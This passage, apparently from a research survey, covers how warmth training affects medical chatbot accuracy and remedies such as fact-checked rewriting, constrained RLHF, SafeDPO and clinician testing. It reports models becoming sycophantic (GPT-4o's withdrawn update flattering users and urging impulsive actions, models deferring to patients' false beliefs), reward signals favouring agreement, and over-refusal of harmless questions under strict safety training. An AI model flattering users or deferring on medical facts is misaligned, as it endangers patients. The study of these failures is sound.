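Medical reasoning got worse in five of the six models tested. The table gives accuracy on Medical-o1, averaged over the four emotions. The warm and adaptive models are the ones trained on the smaller, matched dataset.

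| Model | No emotion | Emotion before the question | Emotion after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, untrained | 43% | 42% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1, warm | 53% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1, adaptive | 50% | 48% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 51% | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1, warm | 51% | 46% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1, adaptive | 44% | 47% | 47% |

The untrained Llama did by far the worst, but only when the emotional sentence came last. It sometimes recommended crisis support instead of answering the medical question. Both kinds of training largely fixed this. Each row is based on only 100 medical questions, so the smaller differences mean little.

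This seems to contradict the Oxford finding that sadness lowered the accuracy of the warm Llama 8B more than that of the original, but the two studies treated unanswered questions differently. EMOFACT's medical scoring gives no credit for a reply that only recommends crisis support, whereas the Oxford scoring would have excluded the same reply if it contained a phrase such as "I can't". The Oxford study also put the emotional sentence before the question, and in EMOFACT that placement hardly affected the untrained Llama either.

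Neither way of scoring quite reflects what a patient needs. Someone who asks about a drug interaction and then writes "I'm desperate, please help" needs an answer about the drugs and may also need crisis support. Developers should count unanswered questions separately from wrong answers.

### Whether the models really became warmer

A study of whether warmth reduces accuracy also needs a reliable measure of warmth. The Oxford study used SocioT Warmth, which estimates whether a text is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues compared this measure and several others with volunteers' ratings of replies for empathy, on a scale from 1 to 5. They counted how often each measure ranked two replies to the same question in the same order as the volunteers' ratings.

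| Measure | Empathetic or colder reply of similar length | Empathetic or short neutral reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 60% | 100% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 57% | 99% |
| Shi and colleagues' five-level classifier | 61% | 91% |
| SocioT Warmth | 51% | 12% |

SocioT did worst, partly because it seems to favour short text. "OK." scored 0.153, while a reply expressing sympathy and offering to listen scored 0.091. This is a concern for the Oxford study because its warm replies were shorter than the originals. But the study's human raters also found the trained models warmer, so the training very probably did make them warmer.

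The left-hand column matters more for developers. When two replies had similar length and content, the best measure agreed with people only 61% of the time, though this is a strict figure that counts near-ties as disagreements. Model judges can tell a sympathetic reply from a curt one, but they are unreliable for the finer differences that tone training aims at. Shi and colleagues trained four classifiers, including the five-level one, on about 45,000 texts with empathy ratings, and none solved this problem.

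### How the two accounts hold up

The cold control is the hardest result to reconcile with the mismatch account. The warm and cold replies came from the same conversations, with the same topics and number of turns. If those features had reduced accuracy, the cold models should have become less accurate too, but they didn't.

One possible answer is that cold replies happen to resemble good answers to test questions because they are short and direct. The mismatch account would then hold only if tone counted as part of the mismatch. A developer who wanted a warm chatbot would lose the same accuracy whether the loss was attributed to warmth or to mismatch.

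A better explanation is that the two studies trained their models by different amounts. Shi and colleagues made one pass through 15,870 conversations, while the Oxford team made two passes through 1,617, so Shi's models processed about five times as many conversations, at twice the learning rate. Shi's models were also much smaller than those in the cold control. Training smaller models more heavily could easily cause general damage that did not occur in the Oxford models. Llama 3.1 8B is the only model that both studies fine-tuned, and the Oxford team never made a cold version of it.

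Another possible problem is that ChatGPT wrote the unchanged replies some years ago. Training a newer model to imitate an older one's answers could make it worse. GPT-4o had reworked both the warm and the cold replies, which may have fixed some of their faults. This would help explain why unchanged text did more harm than warm text on some tests, but neither study tested this explanation.

The format of the questions matters too. In the Oxford study, four of the five warm models kept their scores on multiple-choice MMLU while getting worse at open-ended questions. The multiple-choice version of MedQA that Shi and colleagues used might therefore miss the effect entirely. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoided multiple-choice safety tests because warmth training also makes models worse at following the answer format. The best medical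 evidence on Shi and colleagues' side comes from Medical-o1, which avoids both problems by using open-ended answers. Warm replies there did at most 2 points worse than unchanged ones.

Their prompting experiments, however, support the Oxford view. They gave two untrained models the Oxford warmth instructions and compared the results with those from a plain prompt and from a prompt that put accuracy before warmth.

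| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, MedQA | GPT-4o-mini, Medical-o1 | Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA | Llama 3.1 8B, Medical-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76% | 61% | 55% | 43% |
| Warm | 73% | 63% | 43% | 22% |
| Accuracy first | 77% | 61% | 59% | 47% |

The warm prompt halved Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning without changing any weights, so a mismatch in training data can't be the cause. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy hardly changed, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the model. The prompt also raised Llama's maths accuracy from 39% to 65%.

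The results suggest that both causes are real. The cold control and the prompts make it unlikely that warmth is harmless. The unchanged replies show that a fall in accuracy after warmth training doesn't by itself prove that warmth caused it. The 8.6-point rise in medical errors is a good estimate of what this warmth training did to these five models, but nobody yet knows how much of the rise a neutral version of the same training would have caused.

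### Why warmth might reduce accuracy

The Oxford researchers suggest that models learn the conflict between warmth and accuracy from human writing. People often soften bad news or avoid contradicting a friend, so friendly language and accommodating behaviour tend to appear together in training text. Training a model to sound friendlier may therefore also make it more accommodating. If a patient says her chest pain is only stress, the friendliest-sounding reply may be one that agrees.

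Cheung and Yang offer some support for this. They trained models on several versions of the ShareGPT data and tested whether the models complied with harmful requests. Ordinary warm rewriting made two of four models easier to trick into complying. The researchers then rewrote the users' messages to be blunter and more sceptical, and paired them with warm replies that calmed the situation down. Models trained on these complied less than the untrained models did, and their warmth scores still rose. At least for harmful requests, the harm seems to depend on what a model learns to do from the warm examples. Measurements of the models' internal activity gave tentative evidence that ordinary warmth training ties warmth more closely to compliance.

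Another explanation is that people who compare replies for preference training may reward agreement without meaning to. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a patient insists that a cold needs antibiotics. The model agrees in 20% of its replies but in 40% of its highest-scoring ones, because raters liked the agreement. Training towards the highest-scoring replies pushes the rate of agreement from 20% towards 40%, even though most of those replies correct the patient. Asking raters to reward warmth could cause the same shift if agreeable replies usually sound warmer.

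This explanation can't directly account for the Oxford results, since that study used no ratings or rewards. But the models' developers had already trained them, and that training may have linked warmth with agreement.

### An experiment that would settle it

DPO could preserve accuracy better or worse than SFT. It acts mostly on the differences between the preferred and rejected replies, so features that both share, such as ChatGPT's general style, should do less damage. But it can exaggerate a small preference.

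An experiment could decide between the two accounts by varying the tone of the replies and the source of the conversations separately. Half the models would train on general chats and half on real messages from patients. Within each half, some models would train on warm replies and others on neutral ones.

| Training data | If warmth does the damage | If mismatch does the damage |
|---|---|---|
| General chats, neutral | Little change | More errors |
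| General chats, warm | More errors | More errors, but no more than with neutral replies |
| Patient messages, neutral | Little change | Little change |
| Patient messages, warm | More errors | Little change |

If both matter, the model trained on warm general chats should do worst. The same four datasets would work for both SFT and DPO. In the warm pairs for DPO, the preferred reply would be warm and the rejected one neutral, with the same medical content. The neutral pairs also need a preferred reply, or the model would have nothing to learn from them, so their replies could differ in something harmless, such as British or American spelling. Reversing the labels on the warm pairs would give a cold version.

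One model should rewrite every reply, including the neutral ones, and clinicians should check that the medical content matches. The experiment should include at least one small and one large model, with several training runs of each.

The test would use new patient messages with known correct answers. Each message would appear once alone, once with a sad sentence added and once with a false belief added, and the models would answer in their own words. Adding a multiple-choice version of the same questions would show whether that format hides any loss of accuracy. Clinicians who didn't know which model wrote a reply would mark it as right, wrong or not answering the question.

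The test would also have to be larger than most so far. Suppose the neutral model gets 20% of questions wrong and the warm one 23%. Researchers would need about 900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference if exactly one model answers correctly on 10% of the questions. They would need about 2,900 if the two models' mistakes were unrelated.

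## Changing the tone while keeping the medical content

Developers can protect a reply's medical content without knowing exactly why warmth training raises errors. They can have a model soften the tone of an answer after its content is settled, train for tone and correctness together, or train as usual and release only a version that passes safety tests. They can also combine these methods.

| Remedy | How it protects the content | Extra cost | Evidence |
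|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a finished answer | The rewriter may change only the tone, and a checker compares the two versions | Several extra model calls per reply | One study of physicians' real replies |
| Train for several goals | Errors lower the reward or break a limit | Separate labels for tone and errors | Mostly general safety tests, plus one medical system |
| Choose the version by safety | The developer discards versions that make too many serious errors | Testing every saved version | Mostly companies' experience with live chatbots |

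### Rewriting a finished answer

*From Generation to Collaboration* (Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested rewriting on 163 replies that physicians had sent to patients after prostate cancer surgery. The replies averaged 66 words. Four models edited them using a simple prompt to add empathy while keeping the meaning and writing style the same. Model judges found the edited version more empathetic than the physician's over 90% of the time.

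Two urologists then read the 163 edits by one of the models, Llama 3.1, and flagged 32 for likely inventions or clinical errors. Thirteen recommended follow-up that the physician hadn't mentioned, and 11 contained speculation or mistakes. Four gave unneeded advice, such as that a seat with more cushioning might help. The other four gave false reassurance or caused needless worry.

To prevent this, Luo and colleagues wrote stricter rules. The rewriter must not add facts, diagnoses, advice, warnings or follow-up steps, and it must not add false reassurance or alarm. It should keep the reply about the same length and change only what the tone requires.

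They also built an automatic check. A model splits both versions into separate medical facts, then tests whether each version supports the facts in the other.

Fact-Recall = original facts that the rewrite supports / all original facts

Fact-Precision = rewritten facts that the original supports / all rewritten facts

Low recall means the rewrite lost content, and low precision means it added content. With the simple prompt, the four models did both.

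| Editing model | Original facts kept | Share of facts in the edit that were new |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 80% | 21% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 78% | 23% |

The check is somewhat too strict. Two researchers reviewed what it flagged in Llama's edits and confirmed 73% of the losses and 84% of the additions. Most of the unconfirmed cases were differences in wording.

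Short replies had the lowest precision with every model except Gemini, apparently because the models added content to fill them out. Mistral's precision was 0.88 on the longest third of replies but 0.65 on the shortest. Asking for more empathy also made the models invent more. When the prompt asked Gemini for "extreme" empathy, its precision fell from 0.91 to 0.78, while its recall barely changed.

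There is much less evidence for the stricter rules. Luo and colleagues checked the facts in only 14 edits made under these rules, all by Gemini. Recall was 0.99 and precision 0.93, compared with 0.95 and 0.89 for the simple prompt on the same questions. The urologists didn't review any of the edits made under the stricter rules. Replies that Gemini wrote from scratch scored only about 0.4 on both measures because they differed from the physicians' replies, but they may still have been correct.

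Rewriting also can't repair a bad answer. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an AI draft for a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a reflux drug. The draft said the medicine might require some changes to her diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant. A rewriter that followed every rule would have kept the diet advice and made it sound kinder.

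### Catching a weakened instruction

Suppose someone writes that their calf has been swollen and sore since yesterday, ten days after a knee operation. The finished answer is: "This could be a blood clot. Go to hospital today. Call an ambulance if you get short of breath." The rewriter turns it into: "I'm sorry, that's the last thing you need while you're recovering. This could be a blood clot, so you may want to be seen soon. Call an ambulance if you get short of breath."

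| Original | Rewrite | Original supports rewrite | Rewrite supports original |
|---|---|---|---|
| This could be a blood clot | This could be a blood clot | Yes | Yes |
| Go to hospital today | You may want to be seen soon | Yes | No |
| Call an ambulance if you get short of breath | Call an ambulance if you get short of breath | Yes | Yes |

If an instruction to go to hospital today becomes "you may want to be seen soon", Fact-Precision is still 100%, because anyone who should go to hospital today should also be seen soon. A checker that looked only for additions would find nothing wrong. But Fact-Recall drops to 67% because the original instruction is missing, and a patient who reads the new version could reasonably wait until next week.

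Even 67% understates the damage, because the lost instruction is the one that could save the patient's life. A developer should reject any rewrite that weakens an urgent instruction, whatever its overall score. The checker needs to record how soon the patient is told to act and how firmly, since a fact list containing only "go to hospital" would not reveal that "today" had been dropped. A simpler precaution is to copy urgent sentences word for word and let the model write only the text around them. If a rewrite fails the check, the system can send the original.

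False comfort is harder to catch. Luo and colleagues told their model to leave emotional support out of the list of facts, and their example treats "Don't worry" as emotional support. But telling someone with a possible clot not to worry is wrong medical advice.

The same comparison can screen preference pairs before training. When the chosen reply is a rewrite of the rejected one, as in Tsai and Chen's data, the checker can remove pairs whose replies differ in medical content.

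### Training for tone and correctness together

Rewriting adds a delay to every reply. Training for several goals moves the work to the training stage, where separate reward models or graders score tone and correctness. The usual way to combine their scores is a weighted sum:

score = w × correctness + (1 − w) × tone

The weight w is between 0 and 1. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. It generally isn't, because the combination can cause serious bleeding. In this example, correctness is the share of a reply's statements that are true, and the two weights are equal.

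| Reply | Tone | Correctness | Dangerous error | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very kind, says ibuprofen is fine | 0.95 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.88 |
| Fairly kind, says to avoid ibuprofen | 0.70 | 1.00 | No | 0.85 |
| Curt, says to avoid ibuprofen | 0.20 | 1.00 | No | 0.60 |

The dangerous reply has the highest weighted sum. Four of its five statements are true, perhaps about heat and gentle movement, so the fatal one lowers its score only slightly. Under a rule that excludes any reply with a dangerous error, the choice is between the other two replies and depends on tone.

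Giving correctness 60% of the weight would also fix this example. But even at 90%, a lead of 0.5 in tone outweighs one false statement in 20, and a kind enough reply can always make up for a small enough drop in the correctness score. The size of that drop is a poor measure of how dangerous the mistake is.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, built the weighted sum into direct preference optimisation (DPO). If the preference pairs compare tone and a separate reward model scores correctness, the margin from the earlier section becomes:

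margin = [β × (change for chosen reply − change for rejected reply) − w × (correctness of chosen − correctness of rejected)] / (1 − w)

Suppose the weights are equal and the kinder reply scores 2 points lower on correctness. The margin then starts at 2 instead of 0, so the pair pushes the model towards the kinder reply only about a quarter as hard as if both replies were equally correct. But it never pushes the model away from the kinder reply, even if that reply is dangerous.

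On general safety and question-answering tasks, this method matched or beat reinforcement learning with the same goals and used about a third of the compute. The developer has to train a new model for each weighting of the goals.

### Setting a limit on harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, replaced the weighted sum with a limit. Their annotators judged which of two replies was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. They also marked each reply as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model on the first set of judgments and a "cost model" on the rest, then trained the language model to do the following:

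maximise average reward, provided that average cost ≤ limit

In practice, training maximises this quantity:

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

Lambda (λ) sets how heavily training penalizes harm. It rises while the average harm score is over the limit and falls once the score is below it. A weighted sum keeps this weight fixed throughout training. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and the moderate ones still performed worse than the adjustable weight.

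Three rounds of training cut Alpaca-7B's rate of harmful replies from 53% to 2.5% on prompts that mostly tested safety. Annotators also agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of comparisons, respectively) than when they gave one overall preference (62%).

The limit applies to the average cost, which is a serious weakness for medical advice. If nine safe replies each have a cost of −1 and one dangerous reply has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which is within a limit of 0.

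Later methods change how strictly the limit is enforced, or when. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims for a model that meets the limit with a chosen level of confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty for breaking the limit, so there is no λ to adjust. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model writes each reply.

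*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) would be the easiest version to use for tone. It needs only preference pairs and a label marking each reply as safe or unsafe. If the preferred reply is unsafe and the other is safe, the method swaps them. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair. Then it runs DPO, with an optional extra margin between safe and unsafe replies. In the warfarin example, if annotators preferred the kinder reply but a clinician labelled it unsafe and the other safe, the swap would make the kinder reply the rejected one.

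Kim and colleagues tested several methods on 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless questions, many of which sound dangerous.

| Method | Safe replies to harmful requests | Harmless questions refused, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred reply is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

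Removing bad pairs helped far less than reversing them. This supports keeping kind but wrong replies in the training data and marking them as rejected, as in the matched pairs described earlier. But the strictest method refused about one harmless question in eight. If the safety labels for medical replies covered only false statements, a model could satisfy the limit by saying very little, so clinicians should also mark a reply as unsafe when it omits something the patient urgently needs.

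None of these experiments used medical advice. The closest medical example is in *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an Alibaba system trained with many rewards, including correctness, usefulness, format and users' approval. If the rewards were simply added, one that ranges from −10 to 10 would outweigh one that is either 0 or 1. The researchers therefore put them all on a common scale, using each reward's average and spread before reinforcement learning began.

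The first version adjusted the weights so that every reward contributed equally. Training swung back and forth because easy goals such as formatting improved quickly, lost weight and then got worse again. The final method gives more weight to rewards on which the model is far from its target or likely to be failing, and less to rewards that duplicate one another. In a blind review of 100 hard cases, physicians found 9 severe errors with this method and 21 with equal contributions. The review didn't test each part of the weighting separately. The method is also still a weighted sum, so it increases the penalty for harm but doesn't rule harm out.

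Combining goals can also go wrong outside medicine. *One Model, Multiple Goals* (2026), on customer service for online shops, reports that simply adding a reward for correct reasoning to one for well-written replies made both worse. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that adjusts how much each goal counts at every turn of an emotional-support conversation, according to what the user seems to need. A medical chatbot could give comfort more weight when a patient is distressed, as long as the limit on dangerous errors stays the same.

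### Choosing a version by safety first

With any training method, a developer gets several saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, and has to choose one. Here is an invented set of results.

| Training steps | Serious errors per 1,000 messages | Tone, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 7 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 9 | 4.0 |
| 300 | 16 | 4.4 |

If the developer allows at most 10 serious errors per 1,000 messages, the version at step 300 is ruled out, however kind its replies are. Of the remaining versions, step 200 has the best tone. Step 300 could easily have had the highest combined score, for the same reason that the wrong reply about ibuprofen had the highest weighted sum.

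The developer should set the limit before anyone sees the tone scores, or they will tend to adjust it to suit the version people like. With 1,000 messages, chance alone could explain the gap between 9 errors and 16, so the developer should test the chosen version again on new messages in case it was just lucky the first time.

In Xu and colleagues' review, which model ranks higher can depend on whether they are ranked by wins or by severe errors. A version with extra instruction training beat the equal-contribution model in 36 of the 100 cases, while the risk-weighted version beat it in 32. But the version with extra instruction training made 13 severe errors, compared with 9 for the risk-weighted version. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

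Choosing a checkpoint this way takes little work beyond the testing, but if every warm checkpoint fails the safety test, the developer has to revise the data or the rewards.

### How user approval weakened other rewards

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

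The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the cause.

Adding a new reward can weaken the effect of an existing one, even if the existing reward's weight stays the same. Suppose a reply that corrects the user scores 0.5 points higher on the main reward than one that agrees. If the agreeable reply scores 0.6 points higher on a second reward based on users' ratings, it will have the higher total when the two rewards are added.

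OpenAI's usual tests did not detect the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, as one might expect given that it was trained partly on users' approval. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. OpenAI has since said that problems with behaviour can block a launch even when the measurements look good.

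In a more controlled experiment at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained three versions of a Llama 3 70B chatbot that differed only in the weight given in training to predicted "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can add to a reply. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions from real users |
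|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

The chatbot became more positive and bubbly, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Too much training on the reactions also produced closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The model that predicted the reactions sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because users rarely like being refused.

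Xu and colleagues saw something similar in medicine. Adding a reward based on users' likes and dislikes lowered their model's honesty score from 0.830 to 0.779, close to the 0.770 it had before reinforcement learning. The replies also became shorter, which may explain part of the drop.

Patients' ratings are therefore safer for choosing between versions that have already passed the safety tests than as a training reward.

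### When a system prompt is enough

A system prompt takes minutes to change and needs no training data, so it makes sense to try one before fine-tuning. It is probably enough if the model already has the medical knowledge and can write in the desired tone, and if the prompted version passes the safety tests a fine-tuned one would have to pass. Those tests should include long conversations, distressed patients and patients who insist on a false belief.

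The prompt should put accuracy ahead of warmth and specify when the model should be firm. This is especially important for small models, because a prompt that asks only for warmth can make them much less accurate. Changing the prompt can also limit the damage while developers prepare a proper fix. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the Sunday night after the release, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the old model the next day.

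Training is worthwhile when the prompted model keeps making the same mistake, such as leaving out what to do if symptoms get worse. It is also worthwhile when a clinic has to run a small model on its own computers and can't get both the tone and the medical content right by prompting.

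## Testing a tuned model with clinicians and patients

Once a developer has chosen a version of the model, they usually test it with cheap methods before expensive ones, so that most bad versions fail before anyone pays clinicians or recruits patients. At every stage, the developer should give the same messages to the tuned model and to the version from before preference training, because a score for the tuned model alone can't show what the training changed.

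| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Large losses of knowledge, more refusals, errors about urgency | Whether a reply is good advice for a particular patient |
| Physician rubrics | Whether replies contain what physicians expect | Mistakes that nobody thought to list |
| Blinded comparison by clinicians | Which reply experts prefer | Whether patients understand it and act on it |
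| Trials with lay users | Whether people make better decisions | Rare harms |
| Monitoring after release | Rare harms and changes over time | What caused a change, unless chance decides who gets which version |

### Automatic tests

Automatic tests include exam questions, counts of refusals and the tone measures described earlier. A developer can run them on every checkpoint, but should look at each result separately because an average can hide a serious decline on one test.

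A model's overall accuracy in judging urgency can hide a change in its safety. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for patient-facing chatbots, reports that in Ramaswamy's study, ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of clear emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 64.8% of cases suitable for home care as more urgent than they were. Suppose tone training makes a model calmer, so that it gets ten more home-care cases right and ten more emergencies wrong. Its overall accuracy would stay the same, but it would be much more dangerous.

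### Physician rubrics

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known example of rubric testing. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the test's conversations cover seven themes, including emergency referrals and uncertainty. Each criterion belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions.

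As in the antibiotics example, a reply's score is the share of the available points it earns, but a criterion can also take points away. Here is an invented rubric for the patient with a swollen calf after a knee operation, applied to a curt reply and a gentle one.

| Criterion | Points | Curt reply | Gentle reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to go to hospital today | +10 | 10 | 0 |
| Says when to call an ambulance | +5 | 5 | 5 |
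| Explains that this could be a blood clot | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Acknowledges the patient's worry | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Says it is probably a strained muscle | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 75% | 50% |

The gentle reply loses half its marks for an omission that could kill the patient. If a tuned model made such an omission in 10 replies out of 1,000, its average score would fall by only half a point. Adding a sympathetic sentence to 100 other replies could raise the average by one point, so the model would score higher overall despite being less safe. A developer should therefore count failures on the most important criteria separately.

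HealthBench also has a worst-case score, which takes the worst of several replies to the same message. The survey reports that performance drops by a third on this measure. This matters because a patient normally sees only one reply, and it may be the bad one.

Small differences in rubric scores mean little, since physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. A rubric also can't penalise errors its writers didn't foresee, so someone still has to read complete replies.

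### NOHARM and errors of omission

HealthBench measures quality in general, while the test in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is meant to measure potential harm. Its latest version, from 2026, has 100 cases adapted from questions that primary care physicians sent to specialists at Stanford. Each case also has ten variants with extra details that shouldn't change the advice.

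For the 100 cases, the researchers listed 4,249 actions a physician might take, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action on a scale from 1 to 9. A model makes an error of omission if it fails to recommend an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

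The rates of potentially severe harm varied widely. The figures for the two named models come from *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026), an opinion piece about the study.

| System | Cases with a potentially severe error |
|---|---|
| Lowest rate of any system | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.5% |
| Doing nothing at all | 37% |

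Clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering had the lowest rates. Klaus and MacCarthy conclude that even the best general model gives potentially very harmful health advice almost one time in ten. But these were hard questions from physicians, and Wu and colleagues warn against treating the figures as real-world rates of harm. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues that used 222 questions from patients and found that between 5% and 13% of replies were unsafe, depending on the model. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which are now old.

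Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM, and tone training that rewards shorter, less directive replies rewards the model for leaving things out. Asking general-purpose models for complete recommendations improved their scores, which suggests that they could often have included more than they did.

One NOHARM case shows how deferring to a patient can be dangerous. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, calling her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited her wishes and the lack of alternatives, and said it would be reasonable to try the drug again cautiously. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

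The automatic grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 and 0.78), but it often counted an action as missing when the reply only implied it. This may be too strict for replies to physicians, who can infer the action, but it is closer to the right standard for replies to patients. A patient who reads "your surgeon will want to know about this" may not realise that they should phone today.

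Omissions can also be concentrated in one kind of question. *IatroBench* (2026) scores replies from 0 to 4 for the harm done by what they leave out, with 4 the worst. In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky behaviour safer), GPT-5.2 scored 4, while five other models scored 1 or 2. In several scenarios from another group, GPT-5.2 scored 0. A tuned model could likewise become worse on one topic without much change in its total score.

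### Blinded comparison by clinicians

In a blinded comparison, clinicians see two or more replies in random order without knowing who or what wrote them. Blinding is never perfect in a test of tone, because a rater can usually guess which reply came from the warmer model. It helps to have raters mark every medical error before they choose a reply, so that a pleasant style has less influence on their view of the content.

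The most detailed comparison that includes direct preference optimisation (DPO) concerns infertility treatment decisions, not messages to patients. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) used 8,201 records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. Given a patient's age, hormone levels, scans and history, the model had to explain its reasoning and give five answers: the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, a treatment method such as IVF, a protocol for stimulating the ovaries, and a starting dose.

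The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical version of Llama 3. They then trained the SFT model further in two separate ways, using 1,678 cases weighted towards rare treatments and earlier mistakes. For DPO, the chosen reply was the reference answer and the rejected reply was the SFT model's own answer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) rewarded the model for getting the infertility type, treatment, protocol and dose right. The researchers also tried adding written clinical guidelines to the SFT model's prompt.

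| Version | At least one correct diagnosis | All diagnoses correct | Treatment method | Stimulation protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 87.5% | 16.1% | 73.8% | 63.7% |
| SFT with guidelines in the prompt | 87.2% | 16.1% | 74.8% | 59.4% |
| DPO | 41.3% | 4.6% | 75.0% | 60.9% |
| GRPO | 89.4% | 20.3% | 76.5% | 62.4% |

DPO slightly improved the choice of treatment but more than halved the share of answers with at least one correct diagnosis, which was the worst result in the study. Average accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 76.0%, because it covered infertility type, treatment and protocol but not diagnosis.

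Liu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the two replies in each pair shared so much text that the useful differences were lost. The choice of rejected replies may also have contributed. On the test cases, the SFT model's answers contained a correct diagnosis 87% of the time, so many of the rejected replies in training were probably right about the diagnosis too. DPO would have made those correct diagnoses less likely along with the mistakes. In 300 of the 1,678 cases, the researchers had deliberately included SFT answers with the right treatment and protocol.

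GRPO had the best average accuracy, 77.1%. Physicians specialising in reproductive medicine then compared the SFT answer, the GRPO answer and the plan from the hospital's records for each of 100 cases, without knowing the source of each.

| Answer | How often physicians chose it as best |
|---|---|
| SFT | 51.2% |
| GRPO | 26.2% |
| Original plan | 22.7% |

The physicians also rated the SFT model higher than GRPO for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08 out of 5) and for how practical the treatment was (4.21 against 4.09). These differences were small but statistically significant. Diagnostic accuracy was about the same. GRPO's answers contained invented or irrelevant information less often (15.0% against 18.6%).

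GRPO's reward covered only the final answers, so nothing encouraged the model to keep its explanations clear. SFT had trained the model to imitate whole explanations, which may be why physicians preferred the SFT model's explanations. But their preference doesn't show that the SFT model's plans would have led to more pregnancies or fewer complications, and the low score for the original plans doesn't show that those plans were worse for patients.

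Liu and colleagues' study is evidence that DPO can make a diagnosis worse, but it doesn't measure how clinicians judge a DPO-trained model, because the physicians didn't see the DPO answers. It also used a small model and data from one hospital.

OpenAI's physician comparison, described earlier, is closer to the advice patients receive. OpenAI reports that the panel also rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above those of older models. The new model less often missed warning signs, ignored local healthcare arrangements or failed to ask for details it needed.

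These results provide little evidence about the effect of preference training. GPT-5.5 Instant may differ from older models in its pretraining, its data and several later stages of training, and OpenAI doesn't name the methods in its account. It doesn't mention blinding either, so the panel may have known which replies came from a model. To measure the effect of preference training, OpenAI would have to show a panel two versions of one model that differed only in that step.

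### Trials with lay users

A reply that every clinician approves of can still fail to help the person who reads it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, listed the conditions they thought relevant, and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no chatbot. People without a chatbot could use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a health website.

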